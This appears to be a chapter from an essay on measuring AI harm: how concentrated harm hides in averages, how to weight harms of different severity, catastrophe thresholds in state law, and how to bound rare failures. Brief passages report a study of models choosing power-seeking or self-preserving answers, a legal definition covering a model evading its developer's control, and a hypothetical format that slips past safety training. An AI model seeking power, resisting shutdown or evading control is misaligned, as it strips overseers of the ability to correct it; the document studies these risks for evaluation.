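Even with linked accounts, an evaluator could miss concentrated harm because the grader knows too little about the people at risk. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 questions about health and money that anybody might ask, such as how to manage debt. Professionals in health care and finance invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and the highly vulnerable ones combined several problems, such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3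 then rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, with and without access to a client's profile.

| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, questions about money | About 5 | About the same |
| Medium, questions about health | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

The answers were identical in both conditions. On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe".

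The circumstances people mention when they ask for advice can reduce the problem without removing it. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. The scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than when the grader didn't see the profile.

I would trust the direction of these results more than their size.

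Nobody checked o3's scores against expert judgments, and a grader that has just read a list of misfortunes may mark down almost any answer. If the effect is real, an average would still hide it. Sharma and colleagues found high vulnerability in one conversation in 300. If the same share of users is highly vulnerable, a two-point drop for them would lower the overall average by less than 0.01 points.

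### Measuring concentration

An evaluator can use several measures of how concentrated harm is, and they need very different samples. The sample sizes below are chosen to yield 25 harmful events at a harm rate of about 1%, which gives a relative standard error of about 20%.

| Measure | What it describes | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate by group | The harm rate in each group that the evaluator named in advance | 2,500 graded responses per group |
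| Worst-group rate | The highest of those rates | The same, plus 2,500 new responses from the group that came out worst |
| Share borne by the most affected 1% | The part of all harmful responses that goes to the 1% of users who receive the most | Nearly every message from each sampled user, over two periods |
| Spread of risk | How much harm rates differ between users | Two responses to each of about 25,000 users, if one pair in 1,000 is harmful twice |

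Studying a small group by random sampling requires a large sample. If a group sends one message in 300, an evaluator has to draw about 750,000 messages to get 2,500 from that group. It takes much less work to find likely members with a classifier, sample them more heavily and correct the weights afterwards, though this misses members the classifier can't detect.

Repeated messages from the same person also carry less information than messages from different people. If each person receives m responses, and any two responses to the same person have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten responses per person and a correlation of 0.2, 2,500 responses give about as much information as 890 independent ones.

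The worst-group rate is especially prone to noise, because it comes from whichever group had the worst luck in sampling. Suppose there are 50 groups, all with a true harm rate of exactly 1%, and the evaluator grades 200 responses from each. A typical group will have two harmful responses, but the worst of the 50 will have nearly six on average, for an apparent rate of about 2.9%. With 20,000 responses per group, the worst would show only about 1.2%. A developer who relied on the small samples would try to fix a different "worst group" after every release. Grading new responses from the group that came out worst removes this bias, because the bad luck in the first sample doesn't affect the new one.

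The share of harm borne by the most affected 1% of users can mislead even when the evaluator has graded every response. Suppose 10,000 users all face the same risk and receive a total of 100 harmful responses. Nearly all of those responses will go to different people, so the most affected 1% will have received all of the harm by chance alone. A better test is to find the most affected 1% in one month and calculate their share of the harm in the next. That share will be about 1% if everyone's risk is equal, while a share of 30% would show that the same people are being harmed repeatedly.

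An evaluator can measure how unevenly risk is spread across users without reading everything each person wrote. The evaluator needs to link and grade only two responses per user, from different conversations, and count how often both are harmful. If the average harm rate is 1% and everyone faces equal risk, both should be harmful for one user in 10,000. If both are harmful for one in 1,000, the variance of users' harm rates is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009, so the standard deviation is three percentage points, three times the average rate. This shows whether some users face higher risk than others, but not who they are.

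### What a limit of five hid

Crime statisticians have argued for decades about how to count repeated crimes against the same person. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a large sample of adults about crimes they experienced in the past year. The survey recorded similar incidents against a victim as a series if the same people had probably committed them, and from the beginning its official estimates counted at most five incidents per series. A woman whose partner attacked her every two weeks counted as the victim of five crimes instead of about 24.

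The limit was meant to keep the national estimate stable. A few respondents report very large numbers of incidents, so the estimate can jump depending on how many of them are in that year's sample.

Walby, Towers and Francis (2016), in *Is Violent Crime Increasing or Decreasing?*, report that removing the limit and counting every incident raised the estimate of violent crime in 2011/12 by 60%, and of violent crime against women by 70%. With the limit, estimated violent crime fell by about 5% a year from 1994 to 2013/14. Without it, the estimate fell by about 6% a year until late 2008 and then rose by nearly 5% a year, mainly because of increases in violence against women and violence by domestic perpetrators.

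Counting victims instead of crimes would have hidden the rise too, because the share of women who suffered any violence kept falling. In BBC News' *One in eight women assaulted, abused or stalked, ONS says*, Sarah Davidge, head of research at a charity, pointed out that counts of people affected leave out how many times each person was a victim, and so can understate the difference between women and men.

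The higher level of violence is better supported than the later rise. Some respondents said there had been too many incidents to count, and Walby and colleagues counted each of those answers as 60. Their percentages work out to about 11 such answers in the 2012/13 sample and about five in 2013/14, so a handful of interviews could move the national trend. Without the limit, estimates of domestic violence were nearly ten times as volatile by their measure. Averaging over three years reduced this to about 1.2 times the volatility of the official method, but a three-year average is slow to show a change and can't cover the latest year.

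Britain's statistics office, ONS, replaced the limit of five incidents per series in January 2019. The new limit for each type of crime is the 98th percentile of the number of incidents in a series, calculated over three years, with a minimum of five. For violence it has ranged from 9 to 20. The new method raised estimates of violent crime by 6.4% to 31.6%, depending on the year, but barely affected the long-term trend in total crime. ONS decided against multi-year averages. It separately publishes estimates with no limit and warns that they are volatile. In *Continuing improvements to crime statistics*, Elkin (2019) defended the new method on behalf of ONS as the best available balance between counting more crimes and detecting changes over time.

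Critics had already argued, in *Consultation on high frequency repeat victims in the Crime Survey*, that raising the limit would only move the bias. Walby, Francis and Phoenix (2026), in *Re-sexing violent crime*, estimate that the new limit still excludes 39% of violence against women and 26% of violence against men. For serious domestic violence, it excludes 59% of violence against women and 5% against men. Applying the overall reductions of 39% and 26% lowers women's share of violent crime from 45% without the limit to about 40% with it, so the limit changes the apparent distribution of violence as well as the amount.

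These figures also show how concentrated a harm can be. Capping reports at the 98th percentile should affect only about 2% of them, but it removes about a third of all the reported violence for women and men combined.

An AI evaluator can unintentionally impose a similar limit by deleting near-identical conversations before sampling, or by grading at most six messages per user without weighting them to account for the rest. Either might make the results steadier, but would undercount harm to the people who are harmed most often. The evaluator could publish the figures with and without the limit, as ONS does.

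### Many people at low risk

Even when risk is concentrated, most of the harm can fall on people outside the highest-risk group. A large group at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk, which is the basis of the prevention paradox that Geoffrey Rose described in 1985.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year. One percent of them have a 5% chance of serious harm, and everyone else has a 0.1% chance. The high-risk group would have 500 cases and the others 990. Protecting the high-risk group perfectly would still leave two thirds of the cases. Making the chatbot less flattering to everyone would prevent more cases, 596, if it cut each person's risk by 40%.

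In general, if a share s of users has k times the risk of the others, their share of the cases is

s × k / (s × k + 1 − s)

If 1% of users have 50 times the risk of everyone else, they account for 34% of cases. They would need 99 times the risk to account for half.

The topics that Sharma and colleagues studied roughly illustrate how this might work in real traffic. Software accounts for about 40% of conversations, so if its rate of moderate or severe potential were just under 1%, it would produce almost 0.4 flagged conversations per 100. Conversations about relationships, with a rate of 8%, would produce more flagged conversations than software only if they made up over 5% of traffic. Software's low rate therefore doesn't make it a negligible source of harm, although a flagged conversation about code may well do less damage than one about a marriage.

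Targeted protection also requires finding the people at high risk. If a classifier identified 90% of the high-risk group and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, it would flag 58,500 of the million users, about 15% of whom would be at high risk. The rest might get unnecessary crisis messages or lose access to help they need. Changing the chatbot's default behaviour avoids this problem, but it affects 990,000 lower-risk users who each gain very little, and some of them may find the chatbot less useful.

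The two approaches conflict less than they appear to in the paradox. The 40% cut would lower a high-risk user's chance of serious harm by two percentage points, and a low-risk user's by only 0.04 points. But the high-risk user would still have a 3% chance, 50 times a low-risk user's, which is a good reason to look for targeted protection as well.

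## How to weight harms of different severity

The prevention paradox compares cases of the same serious harm, but real harms differ enormously. A rude reply and working instructions for a lethal dose each add one to a count of harmful responses. An evaluator who wants a single figure that separates them can give each category of harm a *severity weight*, a number saying how much that kind of harm counts relative to the others, and then add up the products:

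severity-weighted harm = rate₁ × weight₁ + rate₂ × weight₂ + …

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary harm rate (as long as each response falls into only one category). So an evaluator who publishes an unweighted rate has still judged all harms to be equally bad, which hardly anybody believes.

Harm rates can be per query, per user or per victim. The severity weight for a per-victim rate only has to reflect what happens to one person, while the weight for a per-query rate must also reflect how many people one response harms.

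Suppose model A causes 100 minor harms and one grave harm per million queries, while model B causes 20 minor harms and three grave ones. A minor harm has a weight of 1.

| Weight of a grave harm | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 101 | 23 | B |
| 10 | 110 | 50 | B |
| 40 | 140 | 140 | Tie |
| 100 | 200 | 320 | A |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 3,020 | A |

B causes 80 fewer minor harms than A but two more grave ones, so the models tie when a grave harm counts 80 / 2 = 40 times as much as a minor one. An evaluator can report this crossing point instead of a score. Readers can agree or disagree with the statement "B is better unless a grave harm is more than 40 times as bad as a minor one", whereas scores of 200 for A and 320 for B hide the arbitrary weight of 100 used to calculate them. Disagreement about the weight affects the choice of model only when people fall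 on opposite sides of 40, so someone who thinks the right weight is 100 and someone who thinks it is 10,000 should both choose A.

The method also works for more than two models. If model C causes 50 minor harms and two grave ones, B is best below a weight of 30, C between 30 and 50, and A above 50. With three levels of severity, the evaluator has to choose two ratios, and the crossing point between two models becomes a line on a graph of those ratios.

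Crossing points have sampling error too, mostly because grave harms are rare. If an evaluator had graded ten million responses from each model and found 10 and 30 grave harms, the 95% range for the crossing point would run from about 25 to 105. With a million responses from each, the difference between one grave harm and three could easily be chance, and whatever the weight, the evaluator couldn't be confident that A was better.

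### Why the average of a 1-to-5 scale means little

Most safety benchmarks don't distinguish levels of severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found 36 that do. Only 14 of those justify their levels in a principled way, for example by drawing on earlier research or an industry standard. The rest rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

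Severity levels are often numbered from 1 to 5, but the numbers only rank the harms. Level 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2, and the step from 4 to 5 is not necessarily as large as the step from 1 to 2, so averaging the levels can be misleading.

Suppose one model gives ten harmful responses at level 3, and another gives nine at level 2 and one at level 5. The averages are 3 and 2.3, so the second model looks better. But if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the second model's responses are about ten times as bad in total. Both calculations are consistent with the order of the levels, so that order alone doesn't determine which model did more harm.

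*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, has GPT-4o score the severity of each test case from 0 to 10. Scores of 7 to 10 cover everything from lethal to catastrophic consequences, so in an average, a catastrophe can count at most 10/7, or about 1.4 times, as much as a single death. *SciHazard* (2026), which tests for dangerous scientific help, multiplies a hazard level from 1 to 5 by a factor for how usable and how novel the model's answer is. A barely usable answer to a question at the highest hazard level scores 1.25, the same as a moderately useful answer to a question at level 2. The two answers might deserve equal weight, but if so, the formula is right only by luck.

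Yu and colleagues weight severity better in their small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They use expert judgement to convert the levels of a clinical scale, 0, 1, 2 and 3, into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Level 3 therefore counts ten times as much as level 1, rather than three times as much, as it would if the levels themselves were the weights.

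Even with sensible severity weights, evaluators must still choose between comparing total harm and harm per conversation. Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's burden of potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, but they assume it has about 20 times as many of those conversations. The burden per conversation is therefore about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude, so GPT-5.6 Sol looks safer for any one teenager despite its much larger total.

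An evaluator who can rank harms by severity but not assign them weights can still publish how many responses per million are at each severity level or worse. If one model has a lower count at every level, it is better under any weights that increase with severity. This test does not rank models A and B, because B has fewer harms overall but a larger number of grave ones.

The counts need to be divided by the total number of responses. If severity is averaged over the harmful responses alone, a model can get a better score by adding mild failures. If model B caused another 1,000 minor harms per million queries, its average severity would fall even though the model had become worse.

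### Whose judgement the weights encode

Facebook faced this problem in 2018, when it first published its figures on rule-breaking content. Its vice president of analytics, Schultz, in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, gave the formula

total impact = views of violating content × impact per view

Schultz then conceded that Facebook couldn't put a number on the second term. Comparing terrorist propaganda with images of child abuse, he said that "we can't numerically compare their impact." Facebook ranked the categories instead, like patients in an emergency room, so that a naked picture posted in revenge went ahead of other nudity. He admitted that the ranking was partly subjective. A ranking is enough to decide what a moderator should look at next, but it can't show whether a year with less nudity and more propaganda was better or worse than the year before.

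OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training ChatGPT to give the most helpful answer it safely can, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. To measure the severity of the remaining failures, OpenAI had a reasoning model sort unsafe answers into negligible, low, moderate and high harm, without showing it the company's content policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an older model trained to refuse, were rated moderate or high harm. For GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, the share was 14.7%.

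These are shares of unsafe answers, and GPT-5 also gave fewer of those, so the rate of moderate or high harm must have fallen by more than 65%. The new training may not explain the whole drop, because the two models differ in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of models that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, the new method led to slightly more failures on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but they think the extra failures were probably less severe. Choosing between the two methods is like choosing between A and B, and a count of failures alone would favour the old method.

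Human reviewers, who didn't see the policy either, broadly agreed with the grader. They rated about 15% of o3's answers unsafe or borderline unsafe, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, a drop of a third. The share they rated clearly unsafe fell more, by half, which suggests the failures became milder as well as rarer.

The four levels are hard to turn into weights because they mix severity with likelihood. "High" covers both an answer whose worst outcome is very severe and one that is likely to cause moderate harm. An evaluator who multiplied these levels by the probability of harm would count likelihood twice. Kempermann and colleagues avoid this by having the grader score severity and the likelihood of harm to the particular user on separate scales.

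Criminologists have taken weights from sentencing guidelines. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index weights each offence in England and Wales by the starting-point prison sentence for a first offender, measured in days, so murder counts for 5,475 (15 years). These weights come from lawmakers and sentencing officials, who have some democratic authority and have had to defend their choices in public. But sentences reflect blame as well as harm. Causing a death by careless driving carries a much shorter sentence than murder, though the victim dies in both cases. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose by mistake, it is unclear which of the two sentences should set the weight.

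Health statisticians use *disability weights*, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Multiplying a weight by the time someone spends in that state gives the years of healthy life lost. The Global Burden of Disease study first took its weights from panels of health professionals, but now relies on large surveys in which members of the public judge which of two described people is healthier. These weights have the broadest support of any in this section, but they measure only health, so the harm to a woman whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her would count only if she became ill.

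Evaluators can also weight harms by their monetary cost. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations by a chatbot might cost a medium-sized platform around $10,000 a year, using damages of $31,591 per case. The damages figure is an average on a log scale, so it describes a typical case, and they put a case two standard deviations worse at $2.9 million. If the damages follow a lognormal distribution, a few very large awards raise the ordinary mean to about $400,000, which makes the expected cost about 13 times higher. The same problem arises whenever an evaluator gives a whole category one weight based on its typical case.

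Some benchmark authors simply choose the weights. *HALF* (2025), a test of fairness, weights severe, moderate and mild uses of AI 3:2:1, so that the mild ones still matter in total. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, has experts rate how appropriate each possible action is, then weights severe, moderate and mild errors 24:8:1. It uses those multipliers because they kept the ranking of models stable, which is not evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

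| Scheme | Source of the weights | Worst harm relative to mildest | Better model, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALF | Its authors | 3 | B |
| SciHazard (hazard level only) | A 1-to-5 scale | 5 | B |
| MME-Safety | GPT-4o | 10 | B |
| Yu and colleagues' teenage benchmark | Expert judgement | 10 | B |
| First, do NOHARM | A search for stable rankings | 24 | B |
| Cambridge Crime Harm Index | Sentencing guidelines | 5,475, if the mildest offence counts for one day | A |

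All five AI benchmarks would favour model B if the extremes of their scales stood for the minor and grave harms in the example. On a scale that stops at 5 or 10, 40 minor harms always outweigh one grave harm, so the model with fewer minor harms scores better, even though nobody designed these scales to settle that comparison.

### Whether enough minor harms can outweigh a death

Any finite weight implies that some number of minor harms is worse than one grave harm. For example, the Global Burden of Disease study gives a tension headache a disability weight of about 0.037, so a headache that lasts a day is equivalent to losing about 0.0001 years of healthy life. A young adult who dies may lose 60 years. By this arithmetic, about 590,000 day-long headaches are as bad as one death.

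Numbers like that are realistic for a popular chatbot. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If a new version prevented a headache-sized harm in 0.1% of its responses, that would be 2.6 million fewer harms a day, and the sum would favour releasing it even if it also caused four deaths a day.

The philosopher John Taurek rejected this kind of addition altogether. In a 1977 article, he imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin because he thought that no one person suffers all five deaths, much as C. S. Lewis thought about toothaches. Few philosophers accept this conclusion, since it means the number of deaths doesn't matter even when everyone stands to lose the same.

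Scanlon's contractualism compares complaints one at a time, but he allows some harms to be added together. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) quotes his argument that the number of people harmed matters when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Many cases of paralysis might therefore outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches could.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns this into a procedure called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone who could be helped has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

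Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* bases the relevance of a harm on what a person could permissibly do to avoid it themselves. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own medicine to prevent it even if a stranger will die without that medicine, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache isn't relevant, because preventing one wouldn't justify using the medicine.

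Voorhoeve also reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could, and 31% thought neither could. Only 4% thought both could, which is what a severity-weighted sum implies. As Voorhoeve points out, the sample isn't representative even of philosophers, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that a weighted sum is morally neutral.

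Tomlin's objection to the relevance view is the most damaging for evaluators because it concerns groups whose members face different harms. He assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and that mild impairments aren't relevant to death.

If you can save either one dying person (group A) or ten people facing severe impairment (group B), you should save B. But if each group also includes 1,000 people facing mild impairment, the case for saving A is much stronger, even though both groups gained the same claims. The people added to A have relevant claims because they compete against severe impairments, while those added to B don't because they compete against a death.

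The obvious repair, comparing every claim with the strongest one in either group, can make adding a dying person to a group a reason not to save it. Under this rule, 1,000 people with mild impairments would beat ten with severe ones. But if a dying person joined the 1,000, the death would make the mild claims irrelevant, and the ten would win.

Choosing between two versions of a chatbot is a choice of this kind, because each spares some people grave harms and others minor ones. Mann's *The relevance view* defends that view against Tomlin, while Privitera's *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (2017) argues that it also requires people to make cyclical choices. The dispute is still open, and Mann (2026) develops the view further in a doctoral thesis.

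People also accept small risks of death for small benefits, such as when they drive to a pharmacy to buy headache tablets. If millions of people do this, a few will die, even though each person's choice was reasonable. This supports adding up minor harms, but mainly when the people at risk are also the ones who benefit, as with Frick's vaccines.

An evaluator can publish something useful without settling whether many slight harms can outweigh a death. They can calculate each model's weighted total twice, once with every harm and once without the slight ones. If the same model has the lower total both times, the dispute doesn't affect which model to choose.

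### A separate threshold for catastrophe

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. This definition is consistent with a severity-weighted sum, but it doesn't specify any weights or how to combine the two. It covers harm to one person as well as harm to thousands.

American state laws on the most advanced models draw a line instead. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

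- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York originally set a different threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces this with California's definition, almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has since adopted a nearly identical definition that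 takes effect on the same day, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The threshold could still change, because a draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

New York matched California's law when it changed its threshold from 100 to 50, but neither number comes from a theory of how bad deaths are. The definition also implies some odd weights. It counts 51 serious injuries the same as 51 deaths, and if its casualty and property limits are equally bad, one death or serious injury is worth about $20 million of property. Lawmakers probably didn't intend to set either weight.

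A good practical reason to keep catastrophes out of the weighted sum is that the total would mostly reflect a guess about their probability. Suppose an evaluator gives a catastrophe ten million times the weight of a minor harm and puts its probability per query between one in a trillion and one in a billion. Over a million queries, the catastrophe adds between 10 and 10,000 to the total. With grave harms weighted at 40, everything else model A does adds 140. Nobody could tell from the total whether the model had become better or worse at handling ordinary conversations.

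A threshold has its own problems. It counts an incident that kills 51 people as catastrophic but not one that kills 50. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate suicides in a year would pose no catastrophic risk under these laws, even though far more people would have died than the threshold requires. Evaluators who reported only catastrophic risk would miss those deaths, so they must also report the weighted total for other harms.

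The state definitions also don't say how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk is "material". Large developers have to define and publish their own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The Health and Safety Executive's proposed limit for societal risk does include a frequency, so an engineer can test an estimate against it.

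## Estimating the risk from rare catastrophic requests

To check an AI system against a limit like the Health and Safety Executive's, evaluators need to estimate how often the system would contribute to a catastrophe. They can rarely do this by counting cases in a test sample, because the requests that matter most may be one in a billion, and the sample will almost certainly contain none. *Tail risk* is risk from events too rare to appear in an ordinary test sample.

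### What zero failures rule out

Suppose an evaluator grades one response in each of 100,000 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing n responses without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This equals 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.003% here. If the rate were any higher, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

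At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, a bound of 0.003% on the failure rate would allow 540,000 failures a week. The volume has probably grown since then. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If those billion users are active weekly and each sends as many messages as users did in 2025, the volume is about 26 billion messages a week and the bound allows 770,000 failures.

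The table shows how likely an evaluator is to see no failures. The first four rows are Kaur's, and the last uses the same formula.

| True failure rate | 520 responses | 10,000 responses | 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

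Such tests can still detect common failures, so Kaur doesn't conclude that they are worthless. If a model fails 1% of the time, 299 responses are enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, the evaluator needs 299,572 responses, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

The bound is looser when an evaluator doesn't know what to look for. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004%. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The lowest rate they could rule out was therefore about 0.003%, seven times as high.

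Test sets often contain many rewordings of the same request, which weaken the bound because, like repeated messages from one person, they each add less information than independent requests would. Kaur calculates that a test set with 25 rewordings of each request, and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, provides only as much information as a set of independent requests about 29% of its size. For 520 prompts, this would raise the upper bound from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

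Readers can't calculate any bound if the developer doesn't publish the count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results in developers' reports and notes that "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures. For example, 499 failures in 100,000 responses round to 0% at the nearest whole percent. The denominators it found also weren't interchangeable, since one result from OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each.

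Kaur gives an older example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but the share of bad responses could be from 0.24% (if each of the four prompts produced one bad response) to 1.2% (if all five responses to each were bad).

Kaur also points out that an evaluator who finds zero failures on one distribution of prompts cannot put a limit on the failure rate on another without reason to think the two are alike.

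### The chance that one query fails

Recording each response as harmful or harmless throws away information. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that asking it once produces the harmful behaviour. The average elicitation probability over the target distribution is the expected rate of harmful behaviour per query.

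For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Jones and colleagues define three kinds of risk:

- *worst-query risk* = max(p₁, …, pₙ)
- *behaviour frequency* = the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ
- *aggregate risk* = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance of at least one harmful response if someone asks each query once

Suppose two models each answer the same 10,000 queries. The first has an elicitation probability of 0.01% on every query. The second always fails on one query and never on the rest.

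| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected per-query rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency (τ = 50%) | 0% | 0.01% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 100% |

The models have the same per-query rate but need different fixes. If somebody posts the second model's bad query on a forum, everyone who copies it will get the harmful response, but the developer can block that query. The first model has no such query to block, and anyone seeking a harmful response has a 63% chance of getting at least one by sending 10,000 ordinary requests.

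### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

A large deployment will include queries with higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast those probabilities from the worst queries that they did test. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p but spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of S(ψ) approaches a straight line at high scores:

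ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For the one-in-n query, meaning the query whose elicitation probability only a share 1/n of queries reach, S is 1/n. Its forecast score is therefore −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability. (The paper prints ln n − b here, apparently a slip in the sign.)

If these scores fall on a straight line, the negative logarithm of the elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the one-in-1,000 query has 0.0001. Their negative logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is 1.5.

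| Query | Negative logarithm | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| One in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| One in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

If the line continues indefinitely, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million. An evaluator who asked 1,000 queries once each would have about a 0.13% chance of seeing a failure. Over 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure would be about 12%. About 90% of the expected failures would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, which a 1,000-query test would probably miss.

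The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. Halving the one-in-1,000 query's elicitation probability would lower the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query from 1.7% to 0.6%, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9%. Jones and colleagues warn about this sensitivity because they fit the line to only ten points.

The theory doesn't guarantee a straight line either. Maximums can follow any of three types of distribution, and only the Gumbel distribution gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink with longer training. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

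### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. To avoid sampling thousands of responses to each query, they mostly calculated the probability that a Claude model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They used a small random set of queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in a larger set.

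Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimating is usually the worse mistake because it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

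The forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 2,000. Many of these errors probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome was below 0.02. But the difference between one in a billion and one in a million matters a great deal to a company that handles billions of queries.

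The method did better in a more realistic test. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term from the harmful answer. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. This test was probably easier because the forecasts concerned much larger probabilities, since 100 responses are too few to measure an elicitation probability of one in a million.

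Jones and colleagues also tried ordinary instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, and measured how often it chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were again close, with a typical error of about 15%. However, they acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can take real actions.

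In all these experiments, the deployment was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 100,000 conversations to a week of ChatGPT traffic means multiplying by 180,000. Jones and colleagues may be too optimistic in thinking that the method could extend to billions of queries because this requires only a little more extrapolation on their graph. A larger population can include kinds of query that the test doesn't contain. Suppose one message in a million uses an unusual format that gets past the model's training half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including one, so the format will almost certainly have no effect on the ten highest scores. A week's 18 billion messages would include 18,000 of them, and 9,000 would succeed.

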